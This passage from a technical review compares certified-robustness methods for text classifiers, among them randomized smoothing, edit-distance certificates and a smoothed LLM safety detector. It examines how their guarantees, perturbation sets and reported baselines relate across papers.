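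Each operation gets its own noise. Synonym substitution uses a staircase-shaped distribution that makes close synonyms more likely than distant ones. Reordering uses random rearrangement, insertion uses Gaussian noise on the embeddings, and deletion sets each embedding to zero with a fixed probability. SAFER's guarantee holds whichever listed synonyms the attacker picks, although Zhang and colleagues criticize SAFER for assuming that all synonyms are equally likely. SAFER's noise does not predict the attacker's choice, so the staircase can help only by improving the votes or the overlap between noisy copies.

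The reported average certified accuracy is 81.7% in tests on AG News, Amazon reviews and IMDB with LSTM and BERT models. That average combines several kinds of attack, so it can't be compared directly with results from certificates that cover only one kind.

In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues, whose method competes with Text-CRS, tried to convert Text-CRS certificates into numbers of edits. Removing the first word of a 20-word text moves each of the other 19 words by one position and the emptied slot by 19 positions to the end, for a total movement of 38. By their account, the Text-CRS certificate can allow a total of at most 20 for a text of that length, even with unanimous votes. It could therefore cover removing a word near the end, but not whichever word an attacker chooses. They conclude that the edit radius is zero for texts of more than two words, and they left Text-CRS out of their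 experiments.

This conclusion is slightly too broad for deletion, because it assumes the text fills the padded length. If the padded length were 50, the limit would be 50, and a certificate for a 20-word text could cover the movement of 38. The objection is stronger for insertion, because a certificate for any inserted word must allow an embedding to move as far as the greatest distance between two words, and the radii Zhang and colleagues report are smaller than that.

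The limit on movement may also come from the proof rather than the classifier. Huang and colleagues describe the noise as a uniformly random rearrangement of the embeddings. If the noise shuffles the whole text, every reordering of a text produces the same noisy copies, so no reordering can change the vote.

### A Lipschitz certificate for edit distance

In 2024, Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher presented a certificate for edit distance that needs no noisy copies. It relies on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much a function's output can change for each unit of change in its input, which here is one edit. If the winning label's score leads by 3.5, and each edit can reduce the lead by at most 1, three edits cannot change the label.

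The method needs no voting and no allowance for sampling error. But a constant that holds for every text must cover the most damaging edit to any text, so the guarantee for an ordinary text can be much too low. Huang and colleagues write in *AdaptDel* that the method works only for convolutional networks and has significantly lower accuracy and smaller guarantees than smoothing.

### The smoothed safety detector

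Chen and colleagues certified an average radius of 2.02 tokens for their GPT-4o detector, but that figure depends on a decision threshold close to zero, so it isn't comparable with a radius of two under a majority vote.

They also certified a Llama-3-8B detector against an attacker who can only add a suffix. They padded the prompt and counted replacements within the padded region. The average radius was 6.41 tokens, compared with 1.54 for the same model at a 10% replacement rate when the attacker can change any token. However, the suffix certificate doesn't cover changes to the prompt itself.

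### The certificates side by side

Where the table gives two numbers of copies, the first is how many the defender uses to choose the label, and the second is how many it uses to certify that label. "Any replacement" means the new word can be anything.

| Method and year | Base model | Changes covered | Unit of radius | Metric | Result | Copies per text | Confidence | Status of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
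| Interval bounds (Jia and colleagues), 2019 | small CNN | listed substitutes for every word | none | certified accuracy | IMDB 74.2% | none | no sampling | proven |
| SAFER, 2020 | BERT | synonyms for every word | none | certified accuracy | IMDB 87.4% | 5,000 | 99% | proven |
| RanMASK, 2023 | RoBERTa | any replacement | words | median radius | AG News 5, SST-2 2 | 1,000 + 5,000 | 95% | approximation |
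| SelfDenoise, 2023 | Alpaca | any replacement | share of words | certified accuracy for changes to 5% of words | 11.5% above RanMASK on SST-2, 26.3% on AG News (relative) | 500 | | masking proof applies |
| RS-Del, 2023 | malware detectors | any edit | edits | | | | | proven |
| Text-CRS, 2023 | LSTM, BERT | synonyms, reordering, insertion, deletion, certified separately | embedding distance and movement | certified accuracy | 81.7%, averaged over datasets | | | theorem for each operation |
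| MaskPure, 2024 | BERT | any replacement | words | median radius | AG News 2 | | | approximation |
| CERT-ED, 2024 | RoBERTa | any edit | words | median radius | AG News 3, IMDB 2 (90% deletion) | 1,000 + 4,000 | 95% | proven |
| Levenshtein Lipschitz certificate, 2024 | convolutional networks | any edit | edits | | | none | no sampling | proven |
| Safety detector, 2025 | GPT-4o | any replacement | tokens | average radius | AdvBench 2.02 | | | proven |
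| AdaptDel, 2025 | RoBERTa | any edit | words | average radius | IMDB 2.86 | 1,000 + 4,000 | 95% | proven |
| CluCERT, 2025 | ChatGPT-3.5 | any replacement in a shortened text | words | average radius | SST-2 1.58, AG News 3.51 | 1,000 | 95% | approximation |

The three approximations use the overall vote share to estimate how much an attacker can gain, which can make the certified radius too large. CluCERT's filtering and synonym lookup add further gaps to its proof.

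### Which certificates imply others

One certificate implies another if its perturbation set contains the other's. This is a way to compare two guarantees for the same classifier, but not to determine which of two classifiers is more robust.

| A certificate for | also covers | but doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| any r edits | any r replacements; moving r/2 words to any position | synonyms for more than r words |
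| any r replacements | r synonym replacements; swapping r/2 pairs of words | one inserted word |
| any number of listed synonyms | the same synonyms in fewer places | one misspelling that isn't on the list |

Moving a word takes two edits, a deletion and an insertion, however far it goes. But the move can change the word at every position in the text, so a certificate for a few replacements may not cover it. Text-CRS assigns a distance of 38 to moving the first of 20 words to the end, and a distance of 2 to swapping two neighbours. Nine such swaps can change 18 positions with a total distance of 18. A reordering certificate can therefore cover a series of swaps that falls outside a small edit radius, while an edit certificate can cover a single long move that exceeds the reordering limit.

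A certificate for arbitrary replacements covers synonym substitutions in every position only if its radius is at least the number of words that have synonyms. An IMDB review has far more than two or three such words, so a radius of that size is too small. This is why neither SAFER's result nor RanMASK's implies the other.

No fixed ratio converts between character and word radii. Changing "intact" to "untouched" is one word replacement but six character edits, so a character certificate for five edits does not cover it. In the other direction, a character edit inside a word, as in "w0rthwhile", changes one word, while adding a space to make "worth while" takes two word edits, a replacement and an insertion. Any character edit amounts to at most two word edits, so a word-edit radius of 2r covers every combination of r character edits. A certificate for replacements alone does not cover them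 all, because an added space can change the number of words.

CERT-ED can also certify characters directly if the defender randomly deletes characters instead of words, but its published radii are measured in words separated by spaces. Chen and colleagues measure theirs in a language model's tokens, which are often pieces of words. A replacement word may have more tokens than the original, and a certificate for token replacements doesn't cover a change in length.

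### How a baseline moves between papers

Zeng and colleagues report a median radius of five words for RanMASK on AG News. The CluCERT paper reports an average radius, rather than a median, of 2.78 words for RanMASK on the same dataset. That paper's test also used ChatGPT-3.5 instead of a fine-tuned RoBERTa model and shortened the texts first.

The difference between a median and an average could alone account for the whole gap. A median of five means that at least half of the texts have a radius of five or more, so the average could be as low as 2.5. The effect may be smaller in practice. For RanMASK on SpamAssassin, *CERT-ED* reports a median radius of six and *AdaptDel* reports an average of 5.09. Both figures probably describe the same run, because the two papers give identical accuracy and median set size.

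Huang and colleagues also re-ran RanMASK on AG News for *CERT-ED*, again with RoBERTa and a median:

| Masking rate | Accuracy, Zeng and colleagues | Median radius, Zeng and colleagues | Accuracy, re-run | Median radius, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 93.9% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 92.4% | 4 |
| 95% | 85.8% | 5 | 88.9% | 4 |

The re-run was more accurate at every rate, but its median was always one word lower. The error in RanMASK's printed algorithm would produce this pattern. The overlap factor could also have enlarged some of the original radii. Either way, four words is a safer figure than five for RanMASK on AG News.

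The main summary in *CERT-ED* reports only one selected noise rate for each dataset, and it leaves out both numbers. For AG News it gives the 80% setting, where masking and deletion both have a median of two, so it doesn't show masking's one-word lead at 90%.

The baseline for interval bounds also varies between papers. Jia and colleagues certified 74.2% of IMDB reviews with their CNN, while Ye and colleagues report 79.7% for the same approach in their comparison with SAFER. The papers define synonyms differently, which may explain part of the difference.

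### Established differences and artefacts

The comparison of masking with deletion is the most reliable, because one team trained both on RoBERTa with the same settings. At a noise rate of 90%, their median radii differ by at most one word on all five datasets. Deletion is 1.4 points more accurate on IMDB, which is about five times the standard error for 25,000 reviews. Its leads of 0.4 points on LUN and 0.2 on SpamAssassin could be due to chance. Deletion also covers insertions and removals. Its radius is at least as large as masking's on long texts and about one word smaller on short news items.

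AdaptDel's gain in average radius over CERT-ED at the same 90% setting is also well established, because it is many times the standard error on every dataset. The averages don't show how AdaptDel would compare with a fixed rate tuned for each dataset.

SAFER's gain over interval bounds is smaller than it looks in the table. In Ye and colleagues' comparison, its lead was only 1.5 points when it used a small convolutional network. The rest of its lead comes from using BERT, which interval bounds can't easily handle. Being able to use a stronger model is an advantage of smoothing, but it doesn't make the bound tighter.

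Several other gaps in the table are artefacts of the test setups. In the matched test, covering all edits lowers the certified radius by one word, not the two implied by RanMASK's five and CERT-ED's three on AG News. CluCERT was ahead of RanMASK by 0.73 when both used the same model and shortened texts, although its 3.51 in the table is below RanMASK's five. That lead doesn't establish a larger guarantee, because CluCERT's formula can overstate the radius.

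A failed training run can also produce a respectable radius. In the *CERT-ED* experiments on IMDB, RanMASK's accuracy fell to 50.0%, no better than guessing, at a masking rate of 95%. Its median radius was still two words, the same as at a 90% masking rate, where its accuracy was 86.9%.
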